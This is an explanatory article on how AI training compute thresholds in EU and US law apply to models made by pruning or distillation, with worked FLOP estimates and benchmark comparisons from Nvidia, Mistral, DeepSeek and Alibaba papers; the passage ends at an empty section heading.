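# Training compute thresholds and models made by pruning or distillation

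## Compute thresholds and derivative models

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation set in a law or a regulator's guidance. When an AI model's training exceeds it, the developer takes on legal duties, or the regulator presumes that the model is powerful enough to need monitoring. The European Union has two thresholds for general-purpose AI models, the class that includes the large language models behind chatbots. US instruments mostly use a third threshold.

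Compute thresholds are easiest to apply to a model that one company trains from scratch. Many models are instead derivatives, built from another model's weights or outputs. A developer can remove parts of a large trained model (pruning) or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation). The result can keep much of the original's ability after a training run that uses far less compute. Whether a threshold applies to a derivative depends on whether the rule counts the compute used to train the original model, the compute used to make the derivative, or both.

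### What a threshold measures

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

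For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate of the total. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that make up the model. The other is the count of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The estimate is then

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which people often shorten to 6PD, with D for data. The six comes from the work each parameter does per token. Reading the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, so four more.

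Training a hypothetical Model P with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. About 640,000 A100 chips running at top speed would need a week to do this, and in practice chips run well below their top speed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and apply it to several existing models without naming them. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Another model with only 600 million parameters exceeds that threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

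A developer with good hardware records can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their top speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30%. The rules differ on which operations count toward the total.

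### Why legislators count operations

Legislators who want to regulate the most capable models need a test that a company can apply before the model exists. Training compute comes close to providing one. Empirical scaling laws relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its dataset, and has good reason to because large runs are expensive. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a company that rents out chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design.

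Heim and Koessler add that training compute tracks spending. They estimate that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they admit is optimistic. A threshold at that level does not affect most start-ups and university groups.

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each of those links is loose. Abilities can seem to appear in jumps while the loss falls smoothly, and the harm an ability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope. They therefore propose using compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, perhaps with a few precautions in the meantime. The results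 of the evaluation should then decide which safeguards stay. EU law already uses user numbers in a similar way, requiring online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks.

Some writers question even this limited role for compute thresholds. Hooker (2024), to whom Heim and Koessler are partly replying, doubts that compute tracks risk well and expects fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, raises a similar objection from a legal perspective. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can drift from its purpose, especially once companies have a reason to stay under the threshold. Better algorithms worsen this problem by letting developers build highly capable models with less compute.

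Heim and Koessler accept the point about algorithms but describe it as gradual progress, not evasion. They argue that, with the architecture and training method held fixed, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model and so gains little by staying below the threshold. Derivative models are a problem for this argument, because a developer who already has a strong model, or can collect its outputs, can use less compute on the next model without giving up a matching amount of ability. The argument still holds if the new model's compute count includes the earlier training run, but it is much weaker if the count restarts from zero.

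They themselves recommend counting only pre-training, the long first run on general data, and leaving out later additions such as fine-tuning. Their reasons are practical: scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would overwhelm companies and regulators. Those percentages date from 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. Even then, the same paper reported that later enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. So a small amount of added compute can make a large difference to a model that already took a large amount to train.

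### The main thresholds

The AI Act itself sets the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which works as a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, appears only in the guidelines, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It also has exceptions. For example, a model that can only turn text into speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP.

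In the United States the usual figure is 10^26, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used in October 2023 as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller definition. The order's reporting duties for general-purpose models depended only on this number, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, whereas in the EU crossing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state and federal bills have also used the number. California's governor vetoed one, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in 2025. A Utah bill with the same figure died in the state Senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, also uses it, and the bill's clause on state laws is under revision, as Broadband Breakfast's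 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

| Threshold | Instrument | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Marks a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Not binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on it. The duties have applied since August 2025 |
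| 10^25 FLOP | EU: AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk. Adds notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | In force. Fines possible since August 2026 |
| 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | US: Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, protection of the weights and results of adversarial testing | Revoked in January 2025 |
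| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers | Both enacted. California's has applied since January 2026; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| 10^26 operations | US: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would bring the developer under the bill's federal rules | Bill, not law |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The delay does not affect the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties already apply, and the Commission can already fine the providers (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

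The 10^25 figure may change, since the Commission can amend it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the figure. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A higher figure would release some models from the presumption but would not settle how to count the operations behind a derivative.

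### Kinds of derivative model

Developers can make a derivative model from the original model's weights, its outputs or both. Anyone counting compute first needs to establish which of these the developer used.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and continues training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as medical questions with good answers. If another model wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model also draws on that model's outputs.

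Quantisation keeps a model's parameters but stores each with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. Model P would shrink from about 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. Quantisation may need no training, since a program can round the existing weights, though some versions retrain the model during or after rounding to recover lost accuracy. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by simple averaging, and the result can also be ready to use without training. A rule that counted only new training compute would put both kinds of derivative at or near zero, however much compute the originals required.

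Pruning removes parts of a trained model, called the parent, from single weights up to whole layers. The pruned model starts from the parent's remaining weights and is usually retrained. In many methods, it also learns from the parent's outputs during retraining.

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, which are either the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token or finished text. The student may start with random weights, in which case it reuses only outputs, or with the weights of an existing model. The Commission's guidelines call the teacher a "parent model", which is easy to misread because the student need not use any of the teacher's weights.

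Three more invented models cover the main combinations:

- Model A has 100 billion parameters. Its developer prunes it from Model P and retrains it on 400 billion tokens with P as teacher, so it takes both weights and outputs from P.
- Model B, also with 100 billion parameters, starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens with P's probabilities. It takes only outputs.
- Model C begins as an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developer then tunes it on 8 billion tokens of text that P wrote, so its weights come from one model and its outputs from another.

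Model A's compute total depends heavily on whether P's training is counted. Retraining Model A takes 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding the compute P uses as teacher. Training P took 500 times as much. If only its own run counts, Model A passes the EU's lower threshold but falls far short of 10^25. If P's run is included, Model A passes every threshold in the table.

In such a case, the different purposes of a threshold favor counting different runs. If the purpose is to find capable models, P's run is more informative, because much of what Model A can do comes from it. If the purpose is also to spare developers with modest budgets, Model A's own run is a better indicator of what its developer can afford. The question of which run the law counts does not arise for a model trained from scratch, which has only one. It arises for a derivative because a small run can yield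 a capable model when it builds on an earlier, large run.

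## How pruning makes a smaller model from a larger one

Pruning keeps the parts of a trained parent that contribute most and discards the rest, so the retraining only has to repair the damage.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer revises an internal list of numbers for every token. Researchers call the positions in that list embedding channels. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons processes the result. All of these parts have weights, so removing any of them makes the model smaller.

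### Scoring, removing and retraining

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that many later developers have followed. The team, at the chip maker Nvidia, first ran 1,024 samples of training text through the model and recorded how strongly each attention head, neuron and channel responded. Those that responded weakly got low scores. To score a layer, the team either removed it and measured how much worse the model predicted text, or compared the layer's input with its output, since removing a layer that barely changes its input does less harm.

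Scoring takes little compute because the model only reads text and does not adjust its weights. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method using samples of 8,192 tokens each. The samples came to about 8 million tokens, which adds almost nothing to a compute total.

The developer then deletes the lowest-scoring parts. Deleting a neuron means removing a row of numbers from one table of weights and the matching column from the next. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model kept all 32 of its parent's layers but went from 6,144 channels to 4,096, and from 24,576 neurons per layer to 16,384. Many combinations of cuts give the same size, and the scores alone do not show which is best. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore retrained 15 candidates on 1.8 billion tokens each, 27 billion in total, and then discarded all but one.

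Retraining the chosen model takes far more compute than scoring, but the model performs poorly without it. When Xu and colleagues removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, its average score on eight tests fell from 74.0% to 35.4%, about the level of guessing. During retraining, the model is trained on ordinary text again, and its weights adjust to the missing parts. Nvidia's team trained its pruned model to match the parent's predictions, which is a form of distillation.

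### Single weights or whole parts

Structured pruning removes layers, heads, neurons or channels. Unstructured pruning instead sets the least useful individual weights to zero, wherever they are, and doesn't change the model's shape. It does less damage than structured pruning. When Xu and colleagues zeroed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B this way, its average on the same eight tests fell only to about 67%, before any retraining.

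But the zeros save little computation on ordinary hardware, because the chip still multiplies them. On Google's TPU chips, Xu and colleagues found that half-zeroed models trained no faster than the full one. Removing half the parameters by cutting whole layers made training 1.9 times as fast, and narrowing the layers made it 1.4 times as fast. A compromise that keeps two weights in every group of four does run faster on Nvidia chips with circuits designed for that pattern. Developers who want a model that is cheaper to run on common hardware mostly choose structured pruning.

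Zeros also make the parameter count in the 6PD formula ambiguous. The half-zeroed Llama has about 4.5 billion nonzero weights, but retraining it on a chip without special circuits for skipping zeros takes as much computation as if all 8 billion were nonzero.

### The Minitron experiment

Muralidharan and colleagues started from Nemotron-4 15B, a 15.6-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on 8 trillion tokens. They pruned it into two smaller models, called Minitron, with about 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, and retrained them on 94 billion tokens. They compared these with Nemotron-3 8B, which Nvidia had trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as the retraining used.

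| | Nemotron-4 15B (parent) | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B | Nemotron-3 8B (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

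Minitron 8B stayed within four points of its parent on all four tests and beat Nemotron-3, which was trained from scratch, on each. Nemotron-3 is an older model, so some of its deficit may come from poorer data or design. The smaller Minitron scored only half as high as its parent in arithmetic.

A second test removes that doubt, at least on a small scale. The team made several 4-billion-parameter models with equal compute. One that started from random weights scored 24.4% on MMLU, where random guessing earns 25%. A pruned model scored 24.6% with ordinary retraining and 37.8% with distillation, in which it learned from the parent's predictions. Pruning in two steps, by way of the 8-billion-parameter model, raised the score to 42.5%. The inherited weights helped on MMLU only in combination with distillation, but on HellaSwag they raised the score from 46.2% to 50.9% without it.

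The 40-fold saving applies to each additional model. The saving for the whole family is much smaller, because somebody still has to train the parent. By Muralidharan and colleagues' reckoning, one training step costs 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10^17 for the 8-billion one and 1.2 × 10^17 for the 4-billion one. If all three train from scratch for the same number of steps, the total is proportional to 4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1. If the two smaller ones need only a fortieth of the steps, it is

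4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 ≈ 4.5

which is 1.8 times less. The parent accounts for about 98% of what remains. The calculation leaves out the trial candidates and the operations that the parent performs as teacher, so the true saving is somewhat lower.

### Pruned models before and after Minitron

An earlier method, *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), used training to choose which parts to remove, adjusting a set of switches alongside the weights until the model reached a target size. Finding the cuts took 0.4 billion tokens, and retraining the smaller model, without a teacher, took 50 billion. The resulting 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% on eight tests, against 70.2% for its 6.7-billion-parameter parent, according to a comparison in *TraceNAS* (2026). On MMLU, however, Muralidharan and colleagues measured it at 26.4%, barely above guessing.

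In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia next applied the method to two models from outside the company's Nemotron line: Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, an open model that the French company Mistral built with Nvidia. They did not have the original training data, and a parent model is a poor teacher on unfamiliar text, so they first trained each parent on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data. This step is easy to miss in a compute count, but by the 6PD formula it took about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP for Llama, nearly twice the 2.5 × 10^21 needed to retrain the pruned model on 94 billion tokens. The paper's figure of 150 times fewer training tokens than Llama 3.1 8B includes only those 94 billion.

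In 2025 Nvidia pruned Nemotron Nano 2 from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion to fit it on a single graphics card with 22 gigabytes of memory. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), Nvidia retrained the pruned base model on about 480 billion tokens, compared with the 20 trillion it used to train the parent. The reasoning version, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, was retrained on about 136 billion tokens and also went through several rounds of reinforcement learning and preference training.

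Mistral used the method on a larger scale. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion, then to 3 billion, retraining it after each step. The smallest model therefore builds on the training of two intermediate models as well as that of the original. Smaller projects have also used pruning. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a Korean model made in two rounds of pruning and distillation, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) reports a Polish one.

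| Pruned model | Parent | Retraining tokens | MMLU, parent → pruned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 380 billion | 69.0 → 69.5 | Sreenivas and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B (narrowed layers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 billion | 65.3 → 60.5 | Sreenivas and colleagues |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B (base) | Nemotron Nano 2 12B | about 480 billion | 78.2 → 74.5 | *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* |
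| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 to 3 trillion across the family | 81.0 → 79.4 | *Ministral 3* |
| Ministral 3 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 to 3 trillion across the family | 81.0 → 70.7 | *Ministral 3* |

The developers made these measurements themselves, and test settings differ between rows. The token counts have risen well above Minitron's 94 billion, so a pruned model's training run is no longer necessarily tiny.

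Nvidia has found a way to train models of several sizes in one run. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) uses a single run of 110 billion tokens to train a 12-billion-parameter model together with 9- and 6-billion-parameter versions that use subsets of its weights. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues extended this in *Star Elastic* (2026) to a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of neurons and uses only a few for each token. Their scoring also ranks the blocks by how often the model uses each one and how much it adds to the output. They used 160 billion tokens to produce 23- and 12-billion-parameter versions of a 30-billion-parameter parent, and they report that these match or beat separately trained models of similar size.

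*Nemotron Elastic* claims a 360-fold saving. That figure matches a comparison with training the two smaller models from scratch on 20 trillion tokens each, the same number used to train the parent. If the parent's 20 trillion tokens are counted on both sides, the saving falls to about threefold.

### Where pruning fails

When too much of a model is removed, retraining no longer restores its performance. Xu and colleagues trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama design on 200 billion tokens, removed more and more of its layers, and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion tokens of ordinary text. The full model averaged 68.6% on their eight tests. After retraining, the pruned models averaged 64.4% with half the parameters removed, 56.4% with 62.5% removed, and 48.1% with 81% removed. The last score was no better than that of a model of the same size trained from random weights on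 the same 50 billion tokens.

Narrowing the layers worked better than removing them. With 81% of its parameters removed, the narrowed model still averaged 59.3%, five points higher than its counterpart trained from scratch. Removing layers also hurt accuracy in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2. After a short retraining, average reasoning accuracy was 51.5% with 56 of the original 62 layers but 44.9% with 52, and the company kept 56.

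Pruning Model P into Model A removes 90% of its parameters in one step, a larger cut than any that Xu and colleagues tried. Model A's compute figures are arithmetically correct, but they aren't evidence that such a model would keep most of Model P's ability. Mistral removed almost as large a share to reach 3 billion parameters, but in three steps and with far more retraining.

The losses are also uneven. Nemotron Nano 2's score on school arithmetic barely changed when the model shrank from 12 to 9 billion parameters (91.7% to 91.4%). On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the number of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries dropped from 17 of 30 (57%) to 9 (30%), though with so few problems the exact size of the drop is uncertain. In the Ministral 3 family, the 3-billion-parameter model kept most of its parent's MMLU score but scored 59.2% on trivia questions, compared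 with the parent's 79.3%, and 23.3% on mathematics with images, compared with 51.3%. It beat the parent on a test of written mathematics, 60.1% to 55.8%, presumably because of the new training data.

A good average score can hide losses of this kind. Sreenivas and colleagues made a second pruned version of Llama by removing half of its layers. It kept 90% of the original model's MMLU score, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.6% to 16.8%. In MMLU the model picks from given answers, whereas in GSM8K it has to write out a solution, and an early mistake can make the rest wrong. All eight tests in Xu and colleagues' average have the model pick from given answers.

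It is unclear how permanent the damage is. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after further training, the same pruned Llama still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K and about a third of the original score on a programming test. The researchers call this suggestive because the model's history differs from that of their controlled experiments. Sreenivas and colleagues got better results by tuning the model on mathematics, code and instructions. It scored 71.1% on GSM8K, against 83.8% for Meta's own tuned version of the full Llama. The two teams used different tuning data and test settings, but the second result suggests that a pruned model can look weak until someone trains it for the task.

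### What the pruned model inherits

A pruned model starts with weights that the parent's training has already set, which is the most important fact for counting compute. Muralidharan and colleagues trained a model of about 8 billion parameters from two starting points, using 1.8 billion tokens each time. The model reached a loss of 2.05 when it started from the parent's surviving weights, and a much worse 3.95 when it started from random weights.

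The inherited training also used far more compute than the new training. By the 6PD formula, Nemotron-4 15B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Minitron 8B's final retraining took about 4.7 × 10^21, a ratio of 160 to 1. The parent's training compute is well above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, while the retraining run by itself used about one-twentieth of the threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of structured pruning comes from the larger parent model's training. They trained models from scratch on 250 billion tokens, as many as the whole pruning process used, instead of 50 billion. The advantage of structured pruning mostly disappeared. A model trained from scratch averaged 66.2%, against 64.4% for one made by removing layers, and another averaged 67.5%, against 66.3% for one made by narrowing layers. Two other structured methods kept a lead of about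 a point. The models trained from scratch also used less total compute because none of their tokens were processed by the larger parent. The experiment covered only one model design and did not use distillation, which might have helped the pruned models. Still, it indicates that structured pruning mainly lets a developer reuse earlier training, and that much of the apparent saving comes from not counting the compute that training used.

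The larger model may have been trained by another company. Meta used roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 8B, and Nvidia could build on it with about a hundredth of that compute, including the preparation of the teacher. With nested models, once the joint training run is over, a developer can extract the 12-billion-parameter model from the 30-billion-parameter one by copying the right weights, with no further training.

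## How distillation trains a model on another model's outputs

Unlike pruning, distillation can work without the larger model's weights. It has three main forms, which differ in where the training text comes from and how much of the teacher's output the student receives.

| Form | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | Access the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Usually people | A probability for every possible next token | The teacher's weights, or a service that returns full probabilities |
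| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | Finished text | Text from an API, the interface through which companies sell access to a model |
| On-policy distillation | The student, during training | Probabilities for the student's own text | The teacher's weights, or a service that scores submitted text |

Developers often combine these forms, or apply them to a pruned student, as Nvidia did with Minitron.

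### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities of each token coming next. In ordinary training, the target is the token that came next in the text, while in distillation it is the full set of probabilities from another model, called the teacher.

Suppose a training text begins "She drank a cup of", the next word is "tea", and the vocabulary has only three words.

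| | tea | coffee | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Push on the student's score in ordinary training | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Push on the student's score in distillation | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two losses are

ordinary loss = −ln q(tea) = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69

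distillation loss = −[p(tea) ln q(tea) + p(coffee) ln q(coffee) + p(gravel) ln q(gravel)]
= −[0.70 ln 0.50 + 0.25 ln 0.20 + 0.05 ln 0.30] ≈ 0.95

The distillation loss reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The remaining 0.20 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Ordinary training lowers the score for "coffee" because the word in this sentence happened to be "tea". Distillation raises it slightly because the teacher gives "coffee" a higher probability than the student does. The student therefore gets information from one sentence that it would otherwise need many sentences to learn.

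*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already trained a small model to match the raw scores of a group of larger ones. The 2015 paper added a temperature, a number that divides every score before the scores become probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely words have more influence on the student. Hinton and his colleagues also got better results by adding the ordinary loss with a small weight.

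Their first test used 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. The large network had safeguards against overfitting that the smaller one lacked, so the smaller network benefited from those safeguards as well as from the large one's size.

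In another experiment, the team removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about which of them looked like a 3.

A large language model often produces more than 100,000 probabilities for each token. The developer runs the teacher over the student's training text and either uses the probabilities immediately or stores them, sometimes keeping only the highest. Comparing the teacher's probabilities with the student's is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. The invented models A and B both learn from P's probabilities.

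### Training on text the teacher wrote

A developer who can see only the teacher's text trains the student on it with the ordinary loss, as if people had written it. Model C learns this way. In the example above, the teacher would write "tea" about 70 times in 100 and "coffee" about 25 times. A student could learn the same probabilities from enough of this text, but it would need many more examples.

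The training text can include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write before an answer. Typically, the teacher attempts many problems, and the developer discards the attempts with wrong answers and trains the student on the rest. The student learns to write similar steps, including the checks and corrections.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, going through the data two or three times. The students had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

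DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on one of the base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps. In this kind of training, a model attempts each problem many times, and the training makes attempts with correct answers more likely.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) |
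|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
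| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on all four tests, by almost 26 points on AIME. Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the reinforcement-learning model on AIME and MATH-500. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning for R1 and its experimental predecessor R1-Zero took about 142,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour), compared with 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. Neither figure includes pre-training the model that R1 was built on.

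The smallest student scored far higher than GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, in mathematics but much lower in science and programming. The starting model also affected the results. The student based on Qwen 32B scored higher on AIME than the one based on Llama 70B, although both trained on the same samples. Training on the 800,000 samples built on abilities that the students already had from pre-training, so the teacher is only one source of a student's performance.

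The teacher may be smaller than the student. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training the company's largest models on solutions written by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to prepare them for reinforcement learning. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters. A law that covered every model trained on another model's text would therefore apply to some flagship models as well as the smaller models distilled from them.

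### On-policy distillation

A student trained on the teacher's text practises continuing good answers, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines on-policy distillation as correcting this mismatch by having the teacher give guidance on text that the student generated.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer to a prompt, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, usually by reducing the KL divergence between them, and the updated student then generates new answers. The student gets a training signal for every token, so it can learn where in a long solution it departed from what the teacher would have generated. Reinforcement learning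 of the kind DeepSeek used gives only one signal per answer, based on whether the answer is right.

This form needs continuous access to the teacher. The developer cannot collect all the outputs in advance, because the text to be scored depends on how the student writes at that point in training. An API that returns only finished text is not enough for the standard method, although *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a variant for such "black-box" teachers. A version in *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) also uses the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning, which the teacher's developer may never have released.

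Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages after pre-training, two of them reinforcement learning. For six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, it replaced those stages with distillation from the 32-billion- and 235-billion-parameter models. The students first trained on text the teachers had written. Then, in on-policy distillation, they wrote their own answers and learned from the teachers' probabilities.

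Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning by using each to continue training an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first phase. Both runs used only mathematics and programming problems. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with reinforcement learning and to 74.4% with distillation. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 42.0% to 52.9% with reinforcement learning and to 60.3% with distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation took 1,800.

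Distillation also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0%. The difference is one problem out of 30, but the pattern was the same on AIME 2025, where distillation raised the share from 83.3% to 86.7% and reinforcement learning did not change it.

The tenfold saving applies only to the last part of training. Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the compute used for the teachers. Pre-training alone puts even the smallest student above the EU's lower threshold. Alibaba later used the same procedure for models that also process images, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) again claims that the small versions took much less compute.

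Results from 2026 confirm that the method can be fast but can also fail. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. A modified form of on-policy distillation raised the student's average AIME 2024 score from 10% to above 41% in 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25% after the same number of updates and 35% after 240. However, the teacher had already gone through 105 steps of reinforcement learning on the task, so the distilled student benefited from earlier training that the comparison doesn't count.

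On a set of logic puzzles in the same work, standard on-policy distillation improved a 0.6-billion-parameter student at first, but the student's performance collapsed midway through training. It then recovered but stayed below that of the 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%. With the modified method, the student scored higher than the teacher.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to fix failing runs. The first is to start with a phase of ordinary training on the teacher's text, as Alibaba's two-phase procedure already does. The second is to choose prompts that suit the teacher. The researchers also question whether token-by-token guidance will work for very long tasks.

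### When distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute

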